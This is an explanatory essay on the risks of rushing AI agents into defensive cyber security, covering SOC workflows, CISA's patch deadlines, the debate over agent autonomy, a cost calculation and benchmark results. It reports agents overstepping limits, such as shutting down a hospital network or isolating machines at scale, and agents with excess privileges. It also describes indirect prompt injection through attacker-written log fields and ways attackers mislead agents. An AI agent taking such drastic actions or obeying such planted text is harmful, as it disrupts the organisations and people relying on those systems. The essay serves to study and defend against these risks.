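# Risks of rushing AI agents into defensive cyber security

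## Defensive AI agents and the deadlines they are meant to meet

A defensive AI agent is a program that investigates or responds to attacks on an organisation's computers with some independence. Most use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model has learned from a large amount of text and produces text in response to text. The agent connects the model to tools, so that the model's output can start a database search, lock a user's account or install a software update. Security teams have begun to give agents work that people used to do by hand, such as sorting alarms, tracing intruders, disconnecting infected machines from the network and fixing the weaknesses that let intruders in.

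Attackers now move faster, partly because they use AI too, and governments have cut the time they allow for repairs. An organisation under that pressure may give an AI agent real power over its systems before anyone has tested what the agent does with it. The agent may then act on a mistaken judgement, such as by shutting down a server that customers depend on. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may also get it to ignore a break-in or do the attacker's work. How serious these risks are depends on the details of the job and on what the deadlines actually require, which is less than some security software vendors suggest.

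### From log entry to repair

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. It works from telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and measurements that computer systems record about their own activity. A large company produces many millions of these records a day, and hardly any of them matter.

At 2.14 on a Tuesday morning, for example, a word processor on a laptop in the accounts department starts a command-line tool, which contacts an unfamiliar server abroad. The laptop's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records both events. EDR software runs on each laptop and server, notes which programs start which others, and can carry out orders from the security operations centre (SOC). It sends the record to a central log database, the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which also receives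 logs from firewalls, mail servers and sign-in services. The SIEM runs standing searches over everything it receives. One of them looks for office programs that start command-line tools, since they seldom have a legitimate reason to. The record matches, so the SIEM adds an alert to the queue.

An analyst now has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it is real and whether it can wait. She checks whether the IT department was installing software that night, whether this laptop has done the same thing before, and whether any other machine has contacted the same server. Many alerts turn out to be false positives, harmless activity that looked like an attack, and she closes those, but she cannot explain this one.

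She checks the EDR record, which shows that the word processor had opened a document from an email late the previous afternoon. The sign-in logs show that the same employee's account reached a file server at 2.31, when the employee was presumably asleep. She is now dealing with an intrusion and has to find out how far it has spread.

The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. The analyst orders the EDR software to isolate the laptop, which blocks all its network traffic except the link to the SOC, and she disables the employee's account. If she is wrong, one person in accounts cannot work in the morning. If the suspicious machine were the payroll server, isolating it might stop everybody's wages, so analysts often hesitate to isolate a server when they would readily isolate a laptop.

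Remediation removes the cause. Someone wipes the laptop, resets the passwords that the intruder may have seen, and installs the update that fixes the flaw in the word processor, both on this laptop and on every other machine running the same version. The SOC often hands this work to the IT department, which prefers to test updates first because they can break other software, and then waits for an agreed maintenance period. Much remediation is not prompted by an alert, because software makers continually publish updates for newly found flaws and IT staff install them whether or not anyone has attacked yet. Government deadlines for repair mainly concern this routine updating.

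SOCs automated parts of the sequence long before language models. Scripted response tools, known as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), run fixed procedures. For example, when a certain type of alert arrives, a script looks up the foreign server in a list of known malicious addresses and, if it appears there, isolates the laptop and opens a ticket. A script takes seconds and does the same thing every time, and its author can read and test it beforehand. But it stops or does the wrong thing when something happens that its author didn't foresee, such as when the address is new or a supplier has renamed a field in the log.

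A language-model agent starts instead from a goal and a set of tools. It can choose its next search based on the last result, read an email or a free-text note from the help desk, and write up its reasoning for the analyst. In the example, it might have gone from the odd process to the email and then to the file server without a written procedure for that path. The same flexibility makes it less predictable. Nobody can list in advance everything the agent may do, and two runs on the same alert can take different steps. Passing a test on Monday's alerts is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent will handle Tuesday's than the same result would be for a script.

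### How much the agent may do alone

An agent's owner largely chooses how much autonomy it has, and there are three broad levels. An agent that only advises reads the telemetry, reports that a laptop looks infected and recommends isolating it, and a person does the rest. An agent that needs approval prepares the isolation order and waits for someone to confirm it. An agent that acts alone isolates the laptop at 2.16 a.m. and leaves a note for the morning shift.

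The same product can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. A cautious organisation might let its agent isolate laptops without approval but only make suggestions about servers. Such choices depend heavily on how easily an action can be undone. An analyst can reconnect a laptop in moments, whereas a faulty database update may take days to reverse. Closing an alert is also an action, though it changes no machine and managers may not think of it as one. An agent allowed to dismiss alerts on its own can leave an intruder undisturbed if it mistakes a real attack for a false alarm.

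When a person must approve an agent's actions, the agent can act only as fast as that person responds, which at two in the morning may include the time it takes to wake them. Approval also protects only to the extent that the approver has the time and information to disagree.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI system will read, rather than typing to the system directly, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A SOC is unusually exposed because attackers write part of the telemetry. Anyone who tries to sign in chooses the user name that the log records, a visitor's browser supplies its own description, and the sender of an email chooses the subject line and attachment names. A conventional script mostly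 stores or compares such text, whereas agents are used for their ability to interpret it.

Privileges are the permissions that an account or agent holds to read data or change systems. An agent that isolates laptops usually needs permission to isolate all of them, since nobody knows beforehand which one an intruder will pick. An agent that investigates needs to read sign-in records and perhaps people's mail. Privileges limit the damage an agent can do through error, injected text or stolen credentials. The rule of least privilege is to grant only the permissions a task needs. Those are easy to work out for a script, because its author knows the task, but harder for an agent that is sold on its ability to handle cases nobody foresaw, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to grant too many.

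### The American deadline

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, can issue operational directives that are binding on federal civilian agencies. These directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Directive 26-04 on how quickly agencies must repair known flaws in their software and equipment. It did so because, according to *BOD 26-04* (2026), attackers exploit unpatched flaws, and AI could help them to do so sooner after a fix comes out, which would leave agencies less time to install it. Chris Butera, then acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, put it more strongly, telling reporters that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security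 Updates to Federal Agencies*.

The directive replaces two earlier ones. Under those, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out, agencies had 14 days to fix most flaws that attackers were known to be using, and six months for older ones. Short deadlines did occur: the security company runZero notes that CISA mostly set two or three weeks but occasionally one or three days, without explaining why. The new directive turns the choice into a rule with four yes-or-no criteria:

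- Known exploitation: the flaw appears in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list that the agency has kept since 2021.
- Public exposure: outsiders whom the agency has not verified can reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet.
- Automation: attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it.
- Technical impact: the flaw gives an attacker total control of the software, or total disclosure of the information on the system, as against partial control.

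CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for each catalogued flaw. Each agency has to work out exposure for itself, machine by machine, and the patching company Automox reports that a machine counts as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise. The four answers give sixteen combinations, each with its own deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, publishes the full decision table in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who have to apply it.

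| Known exploited | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | total | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| yes | yes | no | total | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| yes | no | yes | total | 3 days, with check for compromise |
| yes | yes | yes | partial | 3 days |
| no | yes | yes | total | 3 days |
| yes | yes | no | partial | 14 days |
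| yes | no | yes | partial | 14 days |
| yes | no | no | total | 14 days |
| yes | no | no | partial | 14 days |
| no | yes | yes | partial | 14 days |
| no | yes | no | total | 14 days |
| no | yes | no | partial | 60 days |
| no | no | yes | total | 60 days |
| no | no | yes | partial | 60 days |
| no | no | no | total | next scheduled major upgrade |
| no | no | no | partial | next scheduled major upgrade |

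Under the table, a flaw that meets any three of the four criteria gets three days, as does one that meets all four. Butera gave reporters the same rule, but some published accounts differ. Known exploitation plus total control gets 14 days when the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated, although Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, states that the pair is enough for the three-day limit. The worst kind of flaw still gets three days once the machine is off the public internet, as the third row shows. Automox says it moves to a slower deadline, and uses this example to warn readers against counting criteria. The warning is right for flaws that meet fewer than three criteria, because two can mean 14 or 60 days and one can mean 14 days, 60 days or deferral.

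The deadline for fixing a flaw can change with the circumstances. If a flaw is automatable and gives total control, but no attacker is yet known to have used it, taking the affected machine off the internet extends an agency's deadline from three days to 60. Agencies can also comply without patching. OODA Loop's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* describes the duty as fixing the vulnerable product, disabling it or removing it from the internet.

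In three of the five urgent cases, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in, which CISA calls forensic triage. Smith (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that a patch generally does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends an hour-by-hour schedule, which Inside Privacy lays out in *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue, the agency works out whether the strictest deadline applies and calls in its response team. Between hours two and 24, it saves evidence that would be lost if a machine were powered off, and only then applies the patch. It begins containment between hours six and 24, analyses the evidence during the second day, and completes a written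 report by hour 72.

The guidance has agencies collect evidence before they patch, and coordinate containment with that work to avoid destroying evidence or alerting the intruder. An automated tool that immediately patched or isolated every affected machine would finish well before the deadline, but it might destroy the evidence needed to check for compromise.

Butera said that 1% of flaws would need fixing within three days and that more than 60% could wait until the next upgrade. AFCEA applies these figures to federal agencies in general. Tenable attributes them to an initial analysis at one large agency, which would make them much less certain for other agencies. In either case, the directive relaxes the deadlines for many flaws and tightens them for a few.

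Opinion is divided on whether agencies can manage the small part. Butera said CISA believed they could, and had rejected a 24-hour limit for that reason. According to Smith, Tod Beardsley, who once led CISA's response to vulnerabilities, has warned that overly aggressive timelines can overwhelm IT teams and weaken their sense of priority. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that they assume a patch exists, while the guidance does not address flaws that have none.

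Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. In the meantime, CISA set equally short deadlines for individual flaws. In June it gave agencies three days to deal with a maximum-severity flaw in Ivanti Sentry (SC Media, *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*). On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a similar order for PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. CISA will reconsider the time limits every year, and Automox expects them to get shorter if attackers' AI improves.

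The directive does not order agencies to use AI agents. Its stated rationale mentions AI as something attackers have. The key actions in CISA (2026), the bulletin that announced the directive, are revised procedures, priorities set by risk, an inventory of exposed machines, continued access for CISA's scans, and the check for compromise. Automation has a modest role in the duties Smith lists, which include automated reporting of each flaw's status to a government dashboard. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, paraphrases the operative clause as requiring repair as quickly as possible and no later than the table allows, which leaves the method to the agency.

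Automox calls the three-day limit "an automation mandate wearing a compliance costume". The company sells automated patching, so it benefits from this reading, but it has a point. A process that waits for tickets, maintenance periods and signatures can easily use up three days. However, the product Automox recommends installs updates according to policies that people set in advance, a kind of automation that has existed for decades and needs no language model. Letting an agent act alone because deadlines are short requires a separate argument, which the directive does not provide.

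### Deadlines for cloud companies and in India

The directive reaches private companies through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on fixing flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. A provider that misses this deadline can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, and loses the certification after that.

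The cloud rules are stricter than CISA's in that providers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. They are looser in letting providers reduce a flaw's danger, for instance by making it unreachable from the internet, instead of fully repairing it. FedRAMP also comes closer than CISA to requiring automation. The May preview of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) has providers identify and repair flaws "through automated systems", though that phrase covers any scanner or scheduled update. For finding flaws, the final rule accepts techniques including scanning, penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system) and rewards for outsiders who report problems.

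India's limit is shorter but only advisory. According to CSO Online's *Indian CERT urges firms to contain exploited internet-facing flaws within 12 hours* (2026), the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, recommended in May that organisations patch, mitigate or isolate their most valuable internet-facing systems within 12 hours when attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw in them. CERT-In, too, gave AI-assisted attacks as the reason. The advice applies "where feasible", and isolation satisfies it, so an organisation could comply by disconnecting a system and repairing it the following week.

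### How fast attackers move, and how fast defenders repair

Attackers set two further time limits. The limit for patching is the time between a flaw becoming public and somebody exploiting it, which is a matter of days or hours. The limit for containment is the time between an intruder's first entry and the spread from that machine to a second, which is a matter of minutes. Arguments based on "machine speed" often treat the two limits as one.

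On the first, Tenable states that exploitation can follow disclosure within hours. In two recent cases, it followed within a few days at most. Ivanti published its advisory about Sentry on a Tuesday, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited ones that Thursday, so attackers needed two days or less. A three-day deadline counted from that Thursday would fall on a Sunday. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026). *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. DiMolfetta's report a day later still described the extent of successful attacks as unclear. Both cases were prominent emergencies, which attract attackers, and the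 typical flaw may be exploited much later or never.

The second interval, known as breakout time, is commonly put at an average of 29 minutes, a figure usually attributed to CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report. At that speed, the intruder who started on the accounts laptop at 2.14 would reach another machine at about 2.43. A security company's average covers only the intrusions that its own staff and software observed, which may differ from the ones they missed. It is also a poor guide to any single case, since a few slow intruders can raise an average considerably. But even two hours would be far shorter than any deadline a government has set, and too short for patching. The measures that work this quickly are isolating machines and disabling accounts.

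Repair is slow by comparison and has been getting slower. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, quoted by both Tenable and Automox, found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose to 43 days. Exploited flaws had become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

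Verizon's 43-day median and the three-day limit measure different things, although Automox compares them directly and says that more people could not close the roughly fourteenfold gap. The median covers many kinds of organisation, most of them outside the reach of any federal order, and every sort of flaw in the catalogue. The limit binds only civilian agencies, applies to the small share of flaws that meet three criteria, and can be met by switching a system off. A fair comparison would need the time agencies take to deal with those particular flaws, and there is no record of that yet because the limits bind only from 7 December. The fall from 38% to 26% in the share of repairs completed is harder to dismiss, because it compares like with like and happened before anyone asked defenders to finish in three days.

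## The arguments for deploying quickly and for holding back

Both sides of the argument about defensive agents think organisations repair their systems too slowly. They disagree about whether an agent that will sometimes be wrong should be allowed to act now, or should only advise until somebody has shown how often it errs and how much harm its errors do. Many of the people who want to move fast sell products for doing so, which is a reason to check their figures. But Britain's cyber security agency, which sells no such products, has made several of the same arguments.

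### The case for speed

Curt Aubley runs Sevii, which sells agents that investigate every alert, look for related activity on other machines and fix what they find. He calls this autonomous defence and remediation. Aubley argued for such agents in a series of articles in July 2026, and he stands to gain if readers agree. He starts from the claim that people cannot review events as fast as automated attackers produce them. In *The Defender's Dilemma* (2026), he asks how intelligent a tool can be if people must approve its every step. In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), he concludes that agents should find and fix threats "without waiting for human approval at every step".

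Aubley also argues that the present arrangement is dangerous. Security teams receive more alerts than they can read, which he attributes more to a lack of money than to a lack of skilled people, and an intruder carries on undisturbed when the alert goes unread. He says breaches stay hidden for an average of 241 days before defenders identify and contain them. That average supports only part of his conclusion. It is a good reason to have something read the alerts that people skip, but an agent that only advises could do that. It is a weak reason to remove approval, because if approval takes an hour, removing it shortens a 241-day breach by only an hour.

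Delay also leaves known flaws unfixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. Iain Mulholland, the security chief of the software company Salesforce, says on a Salesforce page that fixing flaws quickly and reliably on a large scale has always been harder than finding them, and he calls agents' help with this "genuinely game-changing". *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) contrasts the defender's procedures with an attacker's automated pipeline, which needs no change advisory board (the committee that approves alterations to a company's systems) and no budget from the next financial year. A company that buys an agent still has this committee, and somebody has to decide that the agent may bypass it.

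The NCSC made a similar argument on 7 July 2026, when it published plans for a national system called Cyber Shield. According to *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026), the agency said that attackers' preparations "that once took weeks can now take minutes", which leaves defenders less time to detect and contain them. It also expected that attackers would soon be able to run an entire intrusion without human help. Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend those systems in real time. Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own network.

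Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists what the system would need, according to Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. The agents must be reliable, explain their actions and cooperate securely across organisations. They must also find and deal with more flaws than people can, and share the information they gather about intruders. Haigh also wants to automate the scanning of important British networks and the blocking of known malicious addresses.

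Some of Cyber Shield is ordinary automation. Scanning already exists in some form, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes, but fully autonomous fixing of flaws does not. The NCSC gave no timetable for the programme, though The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) had reported in May that officials hoped to have it running within five years. The order of work is also cautious. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that identify threats at machine speed "before progressing towards automated remediation". Cyber Shield is therefore good evidence that a government with access to secret intelligence thinks the need is urgent, but it does not support letting an agent change a company's servers this winter, because the NCSC proposes to test first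 and has not yet built the part that would make such changes.

People in the industry welcomed the plan but doubted that it addressed the most common problems. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that his field mostly finds weak passwords, badly enforced sign-in checks and faulty settings, and that sophisticated AI is not typically the cause of current breaches. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings if nobody acted on them. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed about the basic weaknesses but added that security teams cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting. Luban's point is probably the best short argument for speed, because organisations take years to learn how to run a new kind of system and would have to start before they need it.

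Aubley's recommendation is milder than his subtitle, where he calls for taking AI "off the leash". He concedes that outcomes "won't always be perfect" and recommends that teams set different policies for workstations, production servers and critical infrastructure. Agents would repair low-risk machines by themselves, but people would still approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

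### Chismon's case for holding back

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made the opposing case in September 2026, two months after the agency announced Cyber Shield. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports the argument Chismon built on that maxim.

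An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, because they can see whether the exploit ran and whether the malware connected back to them. Automated tools do well with such clear feedback because they can try many variations and keep whichever succeeds. Defenders often lack this feedback. If an agent isolates a laptop and there are no more alerts that night, the agent may have stopped an intruder, the intruder may already have moved to another machine, or there may never have been an intruder.

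*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes the same imbalance, drawing on experience with both attackers' and defenders' tools. An attacking agent only needs to reach its goal, but a defending agent has to find the intruder, work out what they have taken, choose a remedy and check that it worked, while keeping services running and obeying the law.

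Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails may only have to try again, whereas a defensive action changes a system that people are using. Chismon gives two examples of defenders causing the kind of disruption they were trying to prevent: a patch that takes down the virtual private network (VPN) staff use to connect from outside, and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working.

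Someone must also answer for the result. According to Martin, Chismon expects some board members to care little whether an attacker or a botched defence took down their IT, except that a botched defence gives them someone to blame. He concluded that a person has to weigh each action. Shalev Hulio, whose company Dream builds AI for national defence, also wants people to take responsibility, but his article, International Business Times' *AI Autonomy Is Not an Alibi* (2026), argues that autonomous systems will be essential against threats too fast for people. He says the makers of these systems, himself included, should not use autonomy as an excuse. But a company can make someone answerable for an agent's actions without having that person approve each one, so accountability alone doesn't settle how much the agent should be allowed to do.

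Chismon's point about signals applies better to some defensive work than to the rest. After an update, a tool can repeat the attack that the update should block and check whether it still succeeds. Cyber Shield's red agents could test its blue agents this way. No equally simple test shows that the update has left every business process intact, including monthly payroll, so an agent may have only poor evidence that it has broken nothing. An organisation that judged its agent only by the holes it closed would not notice a broken payroll process until the next monthly run.

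Chismon also argued that organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them", because building it will take time and research, and making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem. He advised them to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime and to use AI where errors matter little, for instance to summarise reports on current threats for human analysts. He gave five factors for judging how risky an action is to automate.

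In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. Martin adds that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Organisations that had held back from autonomous agents were therefore not yet visibly worse off for it.

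Defenders can also act instantly without a language model. Some alerts are rarely caused by innocent activity, such as those for a program that copies stored passwords out of a computer's memory. For most of these, MalwareTech recommends a fixed rule that immediately isolates the machine and locks the account, which nearly all EDR software can already do. If the rule isolates a laptop by mistake, an analyst can reconnect it later, whereas a ransomware attack on the whole network can't be undone. Such a rule is as fast as anything Aubley proposes, but it omits the human judgement that Chismon wants before each action. Whether it is wise to let a rule or an agent act alone depends on how often it is right and how much harm its mistakes would do.

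### When it pays to act before a person has looked

A short calculation makes the comparison exact. Suppose an agent has judged an alert to be a real attack, and can either act at once or wait for a person who will judge it correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real. Let *D* be the extra damage avoided by acting before human review instead of after it, and *C* the cost of acting wrongly. Acting at once saves *D* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it pays when

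*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

*D* covers only the damage done while the agent would be waiting for an analyst to respond. If an analyst responds within two minutes, *D* is small even for a serious attack. If nobody looks until eight in the morning, *D* includes everything the intruder does overnight. Hiring a night shift therefore weakens the case for autonomy, while faster attackers strengthen it.

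Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. Its agent correctly identifies 95% of the real alerts (47.5 on average) and mistakes 1% of the 9,950 harmless ones for real (99.5 on average). If the agent isolates a machine for every alert it classifies as real, it makes 147 isolations on average. About 68% of them are mistakes, even though the agent is right about 99% of harmless alerts, because harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 199 to one.

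For a laptop, *C* is 1 and *D* is 10, assuming an idle employee does a tenth as much damage as the head start an intruder would gain. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. The agent's 32% is well above that, so it should isolate the laptop without asking, even though it will usually be wrong. Over all 147 isolations, it prevents 475 units of damage and causes about 100.

For a remote-access gateway, the system through which all staff connect from home, cutting it off by mistake might do 100 units of damage while *D* stays at 10. The threshold is then 100/110, or about 91%, so an agent that is right 32% of the time should not cut the gateway off. To reach the threshold, the agent would have to misjudge about one harmless alert in 2,100 instead of one in 100. Cutting the gateway off would also be justified if the damage avoided were about 21 times as large, which could happen if the intruder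 were about to encrypt the company's files.

So the same agent can be fit to act alone on one machine but not on another. Aubley's exemption for high-value systems follows from the calculation, and so does most of Chismon's caution, since a broken VPN is a case of very high *C*. His stricter requirement, that a person weigh each action, is harder to defend for laptops because, on these figures, waiting for a person does more harm than the agent's mistakes.

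Suppose the organisation rushes and deploys the agent before tuning it to its own network, and the share of harmless alerts that it misjudges rises from 1% to 3%. The agent still catches 47.5 real attacks but now makes 298.5 mistaken isolations, and *p* falls to about 14%. Isolating laptops is still worthwhile, but the extra mistakes remove more than half of the net benefit. The benefit disappears when the agent misjudges a little under 5% of harmless alerts. Someone who tested the agent only on real attacks would not notice the change, because the agent would still catch 95% of them.

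More attacks would instead raise *p*. If 100 of the 10,000 alerts were real and the agent's error rates stayed at their original level, *p* would rise from 32% to about 49%. The dispute over whether AI has increased the number of attacks therefore matters partly because the answer affects *p*.

Repairs need a slightly different formula, because a faulty update does harm whether or not anyone attacks. Let *r* be the chance that somebody exploits the flaw while the update is being tested, and *q* the chance that the untested update breaks something that testing would have caught. Installing at once is better when *r* × *D* is greater than *q* × *C*. If the two kinds of damage, *D* and *C*, are about equal, the organisation only needs to compare *r* with *q*. For a flaw that attackers are already using on machines open to the internet, *r* may easily exceed *q*. For most other flaws it does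 not, and waiting a few days for testing adds little risk.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula requires a value for *p*, and many organisations will probably not have a reliable one, given Chismon's argument about missing signals. Mistaken isolations come to light fairly soon because the people affected call the help desk. Missed attacks are harder to count because nobody reviews an alert once the agent has closed it. Analysts could recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but in the example only 2.5 of the more than 9,800 alerts the agent dismissed are real attacks, so a sample of several hundred would probably contain none.

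An attacker can also change *p* on purpose. If an intruder produces 500 harmless events that the agent mistakes for attacks, the share of its isolations that are right drops from 32% to about 7%, which is below even the threshold for laptops. The organisation would then be correct to switch off automatic isolation, which may be what the intruder wanted. An intruder may also disguise a real attack as routine work so that the agent dismisses it, or provoke the agent into disconnecting a machine that the business needs. A figure for *p* measured last month on ordinary alerts doesn't apply to any of these situations, because nobody was trying to fool the agent then.

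The calculation adds up mistakes as if they were independent. Wrongly isolating a hundred laptops over a month is a nuisance. If one unusual software update made the agent isolate them all on the same morning, an entire call centre might be cut off, and the help desk would need days to clear the queue. Human analysts also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time, and none of them can isolate a thousand machines before a colleague notices.

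A contributor to SecurityWeek describes how an agent's errors can compound when it acts on its own earlier output. Few organisations can guarantee the quality of the data at the start of that loop, and taking people out of it creates "a single point of systemic failure". Salesforce gives the example of an agent that shuts down a hospital's whole data network because an attacker has compromised one unimportant application. The alert is real, so *p* is 100%, but the action is still wrong because it is far more drastic than the problem requires. The formula helps decide whether to take a given action, but not which action to choose.

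*C* is small for disconnecting a laptop because an analyst can reconnect it once someone notices the mistake. Wiping the laptop's disk may do permanent harm by destroying the only evidence of how the intruder got in. Waiting can also do permanent harm if the intruder encrypts or publishes the company's files before anyone reviews the alert. Averages are a poor guide in both cases because a good average doesn't help a company that a single incident has put out of business. An agent's owner therefore has reason to set the threshold above *C* / (*C* + *D*) for irreversible actions, and below it where waiting risks an unrecoverable loss.

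### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that evidence could settle, such as how often AI now carries out attacks. SC Media's *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, another article by Aubley, reports that AI-enabled incidents are rising by 89% a year. MalwareTech cites the same percentage from a report by the security company CrowdStrike, where it measures the rise in attacks by attackers who use AI. Those attackers could include someone who has a chatbot write a deceptive email, which doesn't necessarily make the intrusion any faster.

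Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said in February in its *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that the company's incident responders saw AI used to deceive people but little sign of it carrying out attacks. He expected that to change, and thought incident data would then show faster and more competent attacks. In September, MalwareTech still called AI-run attacks extremely rare. He doubted that AI explained why intruders were spreading through networks ever faster, because they had been doing so since 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

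He also relied on a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and its results were still improving with more computing power when the test ended. Martin reports that over the summer, models from four leading AI companies got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

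Official warnings have since become sharper. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and in December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Both warnings concern what attackers can do or soon will, so they don't contradict the earlier reports that few were doing it. But the low level of activity up to September is now weak evidence about the coming year.

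The two sides also differ over where defenders lose time. Aubley attributes the delay mainly to human review. MalwareTech thinks much of it comes later, after the security team has declared an emergency, while other departments discuss what to do. The whole process can take days. If containment takes 30 minutes after the alarm is raised, he notes, an intruder who needs 29 minutes to spread will succeed even if an agent judges alerts in milliseconds. If he is right, an agent that only sorts alerts will save less time than its buyers expect. To save substantial time, an agent would need permission to change live systems without consulting those departments, and Chismon fears the mistakes of such an agent most.

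Neither side offers much evidence on the most important question, how often agents are wrong in ordinary use. Aubley writes that products of this kind "have earned the defender's trust" but gives no error rate for any of them. Chismon's examples of a broken VPN and a bad firewall rule show the harm a mistake could do, but not how often an agent would make one. In the illustration above, misjudging 5% of harmless alerts instead of 1% was enough to turn a useful agent into a harmful one, even on laptops.

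## Experiments on how agents judge alerts and how attackers' text misleads them

Most public evidence on how often defensive agents err comes from laboratory tests. Researchers record or simulate an attack, so they know which alerts are real, and compare an agent's verdicts with the correct answers. In tests published in 2026, agents did well when they were given the relevant evidence and much worse when they had to find it. Text planted by an attacker can mislead agents further, and how much depends on the model, the task and how hard the attacker tries.

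### Accuracy when nobody interferes

Models score best in tests where the evidence has been prepared for them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the work of a junior analyst. The work included 25 investigations with 229 questions, such as whether anyone had scanned the network for openings, and 135 alerts to judge as real or false. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in the other. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly judged 96 and 31.

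*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether agents could find attacks without an alert to start from. Each agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and had to identify when malicious events happened. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Chona and colleagues' threshold for unsupervised work was finding at least half the events in every category of attacker behaviour. Opus reached that level in five of 13 categories, and the other models reached it in none. Stronger models have come out since that test in April, but the result suggests that good triage scores depend heavily on the detection software that picks out the alerts.

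An agent in a SOC usually has a task between these two, because it starts with an alert and must search for the other evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* by replaying four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM. They gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The agents could query the SIEM before dismissing an alert or passing it to an analyst. All of them used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but they organised the work in five different ways. The best method, which was also the simplest, made at most three searches before a decision and dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70% and used more than six times as much text per alert.

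The agents often took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. One method dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong hour or machine. The agents also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before passing it on, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again.

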